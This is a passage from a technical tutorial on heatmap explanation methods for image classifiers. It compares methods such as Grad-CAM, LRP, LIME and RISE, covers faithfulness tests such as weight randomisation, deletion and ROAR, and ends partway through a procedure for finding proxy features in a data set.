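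Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures with one forward and one backward pass. It modifies the backward pass so that a gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. Suppose brightening a pixel activates two units equally, and the tank score has a derivative of 2 with respect to one and −3 with respect to the other. The true derivative for the pixel is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives 2, so the pixel appears to support "tank" although brightening it lowers the score.

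By discarding negative gradients, the method also loses much of the difference between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same. The method can show which fine details activate the network, but it is poor at showing why the network gave one label rather than another.

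### Dividing up the score: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit *i* has activation a(i) and a weight w(i, k) on its connection to unit *k*,

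relevance passed from k to i = relevance(k) × a(i) w(i, k) / Σ a(h) w(h, k), summed over all inputs h of k.

If a unit has a relevance of 12 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive 8, 6 and −2. The total is still 12, and the input that contributed negatively gets a negative share. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a signed map and takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

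The rule breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel. With 4, 3 and −6.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the shares are 480, 360 and −828. A common fix, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant. With a constant of 1, the shares shrink to about 44, 33 and −75, but they add up to 1.1 instead of 12. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this rule for the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and a different one for the convolutional layers. Both count as LRP because Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints, not as one algorithm. A published LRP map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

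Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks with identical outputs. They use this pair:

```
A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))
```

A and B give the same output for every input, and that output is 1 when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. Suppose the constants take no share of the relevance. In A, the inputs to the last unit contribute 3 and −1, so x1 receives 1.5 and x2 receives −0.5. In B, they contribute 2 and −1, so x1 receives 2 and x2 receives −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both.

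Someone studying a network's inner workings might accept that different computations give different maps, but here the computations differ only in where the programmer subtracted the 1. LRP is still attractive for making detailed maps of thousands of pictures, if the user has full access to the network and keeps the rules fixed.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on feature maps instead of pixels. It requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps into one number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum, so adding up the feature maps with the same weights shows how much each position contributed to the score.

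VGG16 has fully connected layers at that point, so the engineer has to rebuild and retrain it first. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the rebuilt network ranked the wrong class first for 33.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original.

Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by taking its weights from the gradient:

1. Run the network and keep the feature maps A(k) of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
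2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of those maps.
3. Average the derivatives over each map to get its weight, w(k).
4. Compute ReLU(Σ w(k) × A(k)) and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

Here is an example with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells and weights of 0.5 and −1:

```
0.5 × [4 0]  −  1 × [0 0]  =  [2  0]   ReLU →  [2 0]
      [0 0]         [0 2]     [0 −2]           [0 0]
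```

The final ReLU has removed the evidence against the class in the bottom right cell. To defend this step, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the labelled position of the object. The error rate was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU for locating objects, but a user who wants to explain a decision may need the evidence against the class. For this, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would show only the bottom right cell.

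Averaging the derivatives also has a drawback. The weight of 0.5 could come from a derivative of 2 in the top right cell and 0 in the other three. The map would still highlight the top left cell, where the activation is, even though a slight change there would not affect the score.

Grad-CAM's results also depend on the layer used. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has maps of 14 × 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide once enlarged, and Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of bicycles in one photograph. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units respond to edges and textures that many classes share, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located the object progressively worse. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation to give a finer picture. It picked out the stripes of the tiger cat, but this detail comes from guided backpropagation, which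 discards negative gradients.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it distinguishes the cat from the dog. It is a sensible first choice for a convolutional network when a rough location is enough.

### When only the output is available: LIME and RISE

Users who can send pictures to a classifier and read the result, but can't see inside it, can still use an occlusion map. LIME and RISE also work under these conditions, and they improve on the occlusion map by hiding many parts of the picture at once, in random combinations.

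LIME divides the picture into superpixels (patches of similar colour) and makes about 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of superpixels hidden. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output based on which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The heatmap shows each superpixel's coefficient in this formula.

For the redundant tank network, the output is 0 with both parts hidden and 6 in the other three combinations. If all four combinations count equally, LIME's best linear formula is 1.5 + 3 × tracks + 3 × barrel. LIME finds both parts, which the occlusion map missed, but its formula predicts 7.5 for the untouched picture, and the real output is 6.

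Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that superpixels may not match the regions the network uses. RISE instead switches the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid into a mask with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the picture by it. A pixel's importance is the network's average output over the masks that leave it visible. In the tank example, the average is 6 for the tracks, 6 for the barrel and 4.5 for a patch of sky. The sky's value isn't zero, so a value is meaningful only in comparison with others in the same map.

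Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of sheep in which a ResNet50 had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" centred on the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

RISE needed 4,000 runs of VGG16 and 8,000 of ResNet50, compared with 169 for the occlusion map in the earlier example. Petsiuk and colleagues published failures of RISE in which noise remained in the background, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on explaining object detectors, nevertheless describes RISE maps as free of noise. RISE makes sense when only a few important pictures need explaining. LIME needs less computation and is adequate if the superpixels follow the parts one cares about.

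### How the colour scale changes the picture

The same numbers can produce very different images, depending on how a program displays them. In the Grad-CAM example, the sum before the ReLU was 2 in one corner and −2 in the other. A program that keeps only positive values shows one hot spot, while one that takes absolute values shows two equal hot spots. If the program colours positive values red and negative values blue, the user can see that the corners have opposite effects.

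Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, probably because an object can be darker or lighter than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the gradient's sign is useful.

Outliers cause another problem. If most values in a gradient map lie below 1 and one pixel has a value of 50, scaling the colours to the maximum leaves most pixels below 2 per cent brightness. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a 224 × 224 picture, about 500 pixels then share the brightest colour, and the differences among them disappear.

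Scaling each map to its own maximum also hides how much evidence there was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and dog until VGG16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99 per cent to "airliner" and practically zero to "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it means that a convincing map can accompany a class to which the network gives almost no probability. A heatmap should therefore come with the class score and a colour bar. The colour bar is also needed because the colours have no standard meaning. In one figure in *Grad-CAM*, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, while blue marks it in the occlusion maps.

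### "Why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a Shih-tzu?"

All the maps so far explain one class at a time. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users often want a comparison and may misread a map that doesn't make one. Their Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy sorts questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why a husky?") or contrastive ("why a husky and not a Shih-tzu?"). The granularity is a single class or a group ("why a dog?").

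Suppose two regions of a photograph contribute to the scores for two breeds as follows:

| Region | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky minus Shih-tzu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Markings on the face | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The map for "why a husky?" is brightest on the legs and body, which don't help distinguish a husky from a Shih-tzu. The contrastive map, for "why a husky rather than a Shih-tzu?", is blank there and bright on the face. Someone who used the first map to answer the second question would wrongly conclude that the network distinguishes the breeds by their legs.

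For a gradient-based method, the change is small. The program differentiates the husky score minus the Shih-tzu score instead of the husky score alone. For a group of classes, it uses the sum of their scores. Elisha and colleagues adapt Grad-CAM in this way and leave out the final ReLU, because negative values now mark evidence for the other breed. Without the ReLU, the result is exactly the husky map minus the Shih-tzu map. The user still has to choose the alternative class, and choosing wolf instead of Shih-tzu would give a different map.

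They also propose four scores for judging such maps. The two-class score uses a map of the evidence that favours the rival class over the predicted one. The program blacks out the top 10 per cent of pixels on that map, then 20, and so on up to 90. Each time it records the predicted class's probability minus the rival's, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A high score is supposed to mean that the map found the rival's evidence. But the formula doesn't subtract the predicted class's initial lead, so part of every score reflects the network's confidence before any pixels were blacked out.

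### Current networks in 2025 and 2026

Elisha and colleagues compared methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt, and on two sizes of vision transformer. Besides Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, they tested three others on the convolutional networks:

- Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the picture and weights it by the resulting class score, so it needs no gradients but one run per feature map.
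- SHAP estimates the average effect of adding a feature to the picture over many possible orders of adding them.
- Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) extends integrated gradients by also integrating over layers inside the network.

On the two-class score, using ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs, IIA got 25.1, Grad-CAM 22.6, Score-CAM 22.1, SHAP 15.9 and integrated gradients 13.5. The order was the same on ConvNeXt. Three of the four researchers who ran this comparison also helped to create IIA, so its first place needs independent confirmation. Grad-CAM's good result is more persuasive because they had no such stake in it.

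Grad-CAM's performance on convolutional networks didn't carry over to transformers. On the larger transformer, a version of Grad-CAM came last with 12.5. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, scored 14.7. Transformer Attribution, which combines attention with gradients and a form of relevance propagation, scored 18.5, just ahead of the related Generic Attention Explainability at 18.2. IIA led again with 20.1. An engineer who moves from a convolutional network to a transformer therefore has reason to reconsider Grad-CAM.

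These scores all come from the networks' outputs, so they don't show whether a person would learn more from one map than from another. The table compares the eight older methods and contrastive Grad-CAM, with grid sizes for VGG16.

| Method | Access needed | Number of passes | Resolution | Question it answers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 forwards and 50 backwards | Pixel | Which pixels affect the score if they change slightly, averaged over noisy copies? | Still misses saturated evidence |
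| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20–300 forwards and backwards | Pixel | How much did each pixel add, compared with the baseline? | Baseline can reverse the result |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, with a changed rule at each ReLU | 1 forwards, 1 backwards | Pixel | Which fine details activate the network? | Nearly the same map for different classes |
| LRP | All weights and activations | 1 forwards, 1 backwards | Pixel | How does the score divide among the pixels? | Depends on the rules and on how the network is written |
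| CAM | Last feature maps and output weights | 1 forwards | Grid of the last feature maps | Which regions contributed to the score? | Only works with average pooling before the output |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients of one layer | 1 forwards, part of 1 backwards | 14 × 14 grid | Which regions support this class? | Hides evidence against the class; misses thin objects |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM | Same as Grad-CAM | 1 forwards, part of 1 backwards | 14 × 14 grid | Which regions favour this class over another? | Depends on the chosen alternative |
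| LIME | Output only | About 1,000 forwards | Superpixel | Which patches raise the output, in a linear approximation? | Superpixels may not match what the network uses |
| RISE | Output only | 4,000–8,000 forwards | Soft masks from a 7 × 7 grid | How high is the output, on average, when this pixel is visible? | Slow; noise in the background |

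## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the network

Two heatmap methods can give quite different maps for the same photograph and network, and looking at the maps doesn't show which to trust. Even an edge detector, which involves no network, would mark the tank. Users need to know a map's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network computes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this is hard to measure, because anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to the network wouldn't need a map. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. The easiest is to damage the network on purpose and see whether the map changes.

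### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed this procedure:

1. Make a heatmap of one picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the layer below as well, make another map, and continue down to the first layer.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

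Randomising the weights in every layer erases everything the network learned. If the heatmap still looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a heatmap changes when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. It randomises the layers of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, and repeats the test on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same however many layers were random.

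Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, but the signs of the values had changed almost at once. Four pixels are enough to show how both can be true:

```
trained network      4  −3   2  −1
randomised network   4   3  −2  −1
```

Maps of absolute values are identical for a trained network and a ruined one, so their rank correlation is 1 and a viewer would see no difference. If the maps keep the signs, the correlation is only 0.2.

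The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this multiplication puts the picture's structure into the map whatever the network's weights are. Since a black baseline gives every black pixel an importance of zero, the map of a white digit on black shows the digit's outline even when the gradients are random.

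The result can also depend on how the program compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation scored about the same on SSIM, although only Grad-CAM passed overall.

A second version of the test randomises the labels instead of the weights. The experimenter shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it matches more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Gradient maps changed substantially in this test, but guided backpropagation still gave most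 of a digit positive importance, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. This version is slower than randomising the weights, which takes minutes, because it requires a whole training run.

### Why guided backpropagation looks like an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a network that has a single convolutional layer and adds up all its ReLU responses. The derivative for a pixel is then the sum of the weights that connect it to active filter positions. Suppose the filter has −1, 0 and 1 in each row, and every row of the picture is dark on the left and bright on the right:

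```
brightness    2   2   2   9   9   9
derivative    0  −3  −3   3   3   0
```

The filter is active only at the two positions next to the edge. In uniform areas, neighbouring positions are all in the same state, so the derivative doesn't vary. Random weights would give different values, but the derivative would still change at the edge because the pattern of active positions changes there. A network with random weights therefore produces maps that show edges, even though it has learned nothing.

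This also applies to the ordinary gradient, which nevertheless passes the test in deep networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the difference in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. For example, a patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0 might pass through four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters output 1, and the other two output −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The weights of the two active filters add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness, so together the active filters contain a copy of their input.

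In the ordinary gradient, later layers multiply these filters by positive and negative numbers. If those numbers are random, the copies largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative numbers, so the copies add up. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input picture, whichever class is being explained. On the order of a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough for a close copy. The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained weights, but they saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the maps for randomly chosen classes were almost identical to the map for the top class.

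### How much a pass or a failure proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can make a method fail the test. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one probably will too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both networks, so they would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, may cause the same problem.

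Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, which shows that its maps can depend on the weights. The original worry remains for anyone explaining an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the maps hardly changed on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

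Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C),

where C is a small constant. For two identical maps it equals 1. Now suppose a useless program ignores the network and draws fresh random noise each time. The covariance is about zero, and with variances of 1 and C = 0.01 the factor is 0.01 / 2.01, or 0.005. The noise gets a nearly perfect score for changing when the network changes. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

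They also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after weights are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and the lake should stay dark on every map. Parts of the picture that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3 per cent. Maps of ResNets should also stay similar because these networks pass a copy of the signal around each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that had changed completely would have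 been wrong.

They advise using the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped to create LRP, which tends to score badly on the test, but their argument about noise is simple arithmetic and holds regardless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a transformer designed to be interpretable, still uses the test. It reports that the model's maps changed when the weights were randomised and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. This overstates the result, because maps of random noise would also have changed.

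### Removing the pixels ranked highest

A map that passes may still mark the wrong pixels. The deletion test measures whether the marked pixels affect the output. The program ranks all pixels by their value on the heatmap, replaces the highest with a fill such as grey or black, and records the class probability as it removes more. It then does the same with pixels in random order. Suppose the results for "tank" are these:

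| Pixels removed | Probability, highest-ranked first | Probability, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 94% |
| 25% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 75% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 26.75 under the first curve and 45.5 under the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. A smaller area means the map ranked influential pixels higher. The area of 26.75 would mean little without the random column, because removing half of a photograph harms most networks.

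Insertion reverses the deletion test. It starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a larger area under the score curve is better. The two tests can rate the same map differently. For the network that recognises a tank from either its tracks or its barrel, a map that marks only the tracks does very well on insertion, because restoring the tracks brings back the full score. It does badly on deletion, because the barrel keeps the score up after the tracks have gone. It makes sense to run both tests, as Petsiuk and colleagues did when evaluating RISE.

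Binder and colleagues compared deletion with weight randomisation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 most important patches of each picture with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test. This is possibly because guided backpropagation marks sharp detail, and blurring that detail may lower the score of many classes even if the map has no information about the class in question. Adding an edge detector to the comparison would test this. If the detector does as well as the heatmap, the heatmap's good score is not evidence of faithfulness.

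The fill affects deletion as it does occlusion maps. Elisha and colleagues used black in their contrastive version of the test, then repeated it with blur, noise and other fills, and they report the same trends. That is reassuring about their ranking of methods, but all of these fills produce pictures unlike anything in the training data.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet to an accuracy of 76.68 per cent, then replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in the test pictures with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

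Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. It removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every picture in the training and test sets, then trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. A better heatmap should make the accuracy fall further.

They first checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless inputs were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

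They then tested 18 versions of the heatmap methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks each time, 1,350 in all. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. The difference can arise because positive and negative gradients cancel when averaged. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, the average is 0 but the average of the squares is 9.

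One serious problem with ROAR, for anyone looking for proxy features, is that it can give a correct heatmap a bad score. Suppose a network recognises tanks by the overcast sky, and a heatmap correctly marks the sky. ROAR removes the sky from every picture and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the tank itself. Accuracy stays high, so the heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, and propose watching for a sudden drop as more of each picture is removed. In the tank example, though, accuracy would drop only after the tank had been removed too.

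#### Blurring a map improves its score

Another problem is that heatmaps with certain shapes score better on ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo removed parts of bird photographs without using any heatmap. They deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

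| Area removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither condition used any information about the network, but ROAR would score the rectangle as a much better explanation. This is because a network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not when a whole wing is missing.

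This suggested a way to improve a score without improving the explanation. Song and colleagues blurred each heatmap before removing the pixels. The blur used only the heatmap, so it could not add information about the network. Yet the blurred map got a better average score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three collections of pictures. A different filter, which spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels, helped in 74 of 81. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions, had the same bias: blurring helped in 78 comparisons and the other filter in 76. The effect was inconclusive only for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

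They also give a two-pixel example in which the processed map contains no information about the network. The label depends only on the first pixel. One network's heatmap marks the first pixel and another's marks the second. A program then changes every map to mark the first pixel. The ROAR score improves because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label, even though the map is now the same for every network. ROAR therefore partly measures where the data contain information about the class, whether or not a network uses it.

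An earlier experiment fits this account. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. It slightly outperformed the method the paper introduces, but that method did equally well once its maps were smoothed. A fair use of ROAR would therefore compare each map with random patches of similar size and smoothness as well as with random pixels. ROAR is a test for choosing among methods, because retraining a network many times to check a map of one photograph is impractical for most users.

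### Planting a cue

The tests so far have no known right answer to compare the heatmap with. An experimenter can create one by building a task in which the network has to use a particular part of the picture. The experimenter adds a marker to the training pictures, links it to the label, trains a network, and checks that the network depends on the marker by removing it and measuring the fall in accuracy. The next step is to measure how much of the heatmap falls on the marker. A marker of 16 × 16 pixels covers 0.51 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture, so if it receives 40 per cent of the heatmap's total brightness, it has about 78 times its share by area.

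Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures and trained two networks on them, one to identify the digit and one to identify what had been added. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Because the networks used the same pictures, only the task determined which object mattered. The gradient map and guided backpropagation both marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, whereas an edge detector would have marked both objects for each network.

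A harder task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs joined together, such as an espresso and a baboon. In each pair, one photograph came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that did not. After training, the network was right about 77 per cent of the time, and in the published examples both methods marked only the espresso. They marked both halves for a random network or one that had not been trained on this task.

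These results rest on examples that Yona and Greenfeld inspected by eye. The correct answer is also less certain in the second task than in the first, because a network could use the baboon to work out which half to ignore, and a faithful map should then mark the baboon too. More broadly, planted cues are usually small and separate from the rest of the image, so a method that finds a rectangle might still miss a cue that runs through the whole picture, such as overall brightness or a compression trace. The experimenter also knows where to look, which makes the task easier than finding a proxy feature nobody suspects.

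### Agreement with radiologists is a different measurement

Many evaluations replace the planted cue with an outline that a person draws around the object, and score how well the heatmap matches it. Grad-CAM's final ReLU was defended with a test of this kind, in which it reduced the error in locating objects. Such a test measures whether the network's apparent evidence is where a person would look, not whether the heatmap is faithful to the network.

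Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, applied seven heatmap methods to networks that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays, and compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Other radiologists marked the same images to establish how well people agree with one another. One of the study's measures divides the area the two markings share by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, a heatmap marks 600, and 200 pixels are in both, the score is 200 / (400 + 600 − 200) = 0.25.

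Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

A poor match has at least two possible causes. The heatmap may misrepresent a network that used the right area, which is likely for small abnormalities because Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse. Alternatively, the heatmap may be correct and the network may have used evidence other than the abnormality, such as a label printed on the X-ray. The overlap score does not distinguish between these causes. A good match can also be misleading if the method tends to mark whatever stands out in a picture. Still, a poor match is a good reason for a hospital not to treat a heatmap as an outline of the disease.

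### What a complete and linear map cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for some methods no amount of testing will make the maps reliable for every network. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- A method is complete if the importances add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline.
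- It is linear if the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both. People usually count completeness as an advantage, but one pixel is enough to show the problem. Let its value be 2 and its baseline 0, and take three networks that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the actual value:

| Output as a function of the pixel x | Importance | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
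|---|---|---|
| x / 2 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Equal to x up to 1, then constant | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −0.1 |

Completeness makes the importance 1 in every case, so a user who sees that number can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. With many pixels, completeness determines only their total importance, and the proof also requires linearity.

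The theorem states this in terms of a yes-or-no question about the network's behaviour, for example whether it responds to small changes in a given feature. A user answers by applying some rule to the importances. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is its chance of saying no when the answer is no, both for the least favourable networks. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

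Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it. The result holds only if the possible networks include functions with bends like those in the table, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily meet. If the user knew that the network was a straight line, they could divide the importance, 1, by the distance, 2, to get the slope, 0.5.

The theorem shows that the guarantee fails in the worst case, but not how often integrated gradients misleads people about networks trained on real photographs. It also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, occlusion maps and Grad-CAM, but these have the weaknesses already described. The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then running the network enough times to answer it. Darkening photographs to expose a brightness detector is a test of this kind.

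### When equally good networks have different maps

Even a faithful map describes only one network, and another network with the same accuracy may use different evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that predict human judgements. Their data were 1,367 AI-generated images, each rated by 25 people for how authentic it looked. They took six networks already trained for other purposes, kept their weights fixed, and trained a few extra layers on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times with different random starts and divisions of the images.

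Across the six networks, the correlation between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Some pairs were very close, such as DenseNet161 at 0.63 and a ResNet trained by a method called Barlow Twins at 0.62. Because people's ratings are inconsistent, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82.

Within one architecture, the Grad-CAM maps from the ten trainings were similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. This is a lenient test, because all ten versions shared the same frozen convolutional layers. Between architectures, the Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately at best. Occlusion maps that combined three patch sizes had average correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19. LIME's maps also agreed poorly, but its linear formula was only a moderate fit to the networks.

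Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what the networks used. People who found an image authentic usually rated its quality highly too. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that quality could account for, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks but remained between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. The VGG networks had predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality, so their maps ought to differ from the rest. The remaining disagreement could come from other differences in evidence or from noise in the maps, and comparing maps can't separate the two.

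Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73. An occlusion map of this combined predictor took several hours to compute for a single image. The map still showed only which parts of the image mattered to the networks, and the 25 people may have looked at different parts.

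## Searching a data set for proxy features

A heatmap explains a network's decision about a single photograph, but an engineer who suspects a proxy feature needs to know about thousands of decisions, including some about future photographs. One map can suggest what the network relies on, but confirming it requires a search of the whole data set and a further test.

Researchers often call a network that relies on a proxy feature a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Removing a suspected cue can also show whether a network relies on it.

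### From many heatmaps to a tested hypothesis

The search has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture of one class, using the same method and settings throughout. Include the pictures the network classifies correctly, since a proxy feature mostly produces right answers.
2. Group the maps by similarity, so that a person can look at a few from each group instead of thousands.
3. Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "the network recognises horses by a logo in the corner".
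4. Remove the cue from pictures that have it, add it to pictures of other classes, and measure the accuracy each time.

The table shows what the last step might find for two imaginary networks, one that uses the logo and one that doesn't.

| Test photographs | Accuracy if the network uses the logo | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40 horses with a logo, unaltered | 95% | 90% |
| The same 40, logo painted over | 40% | 90% |
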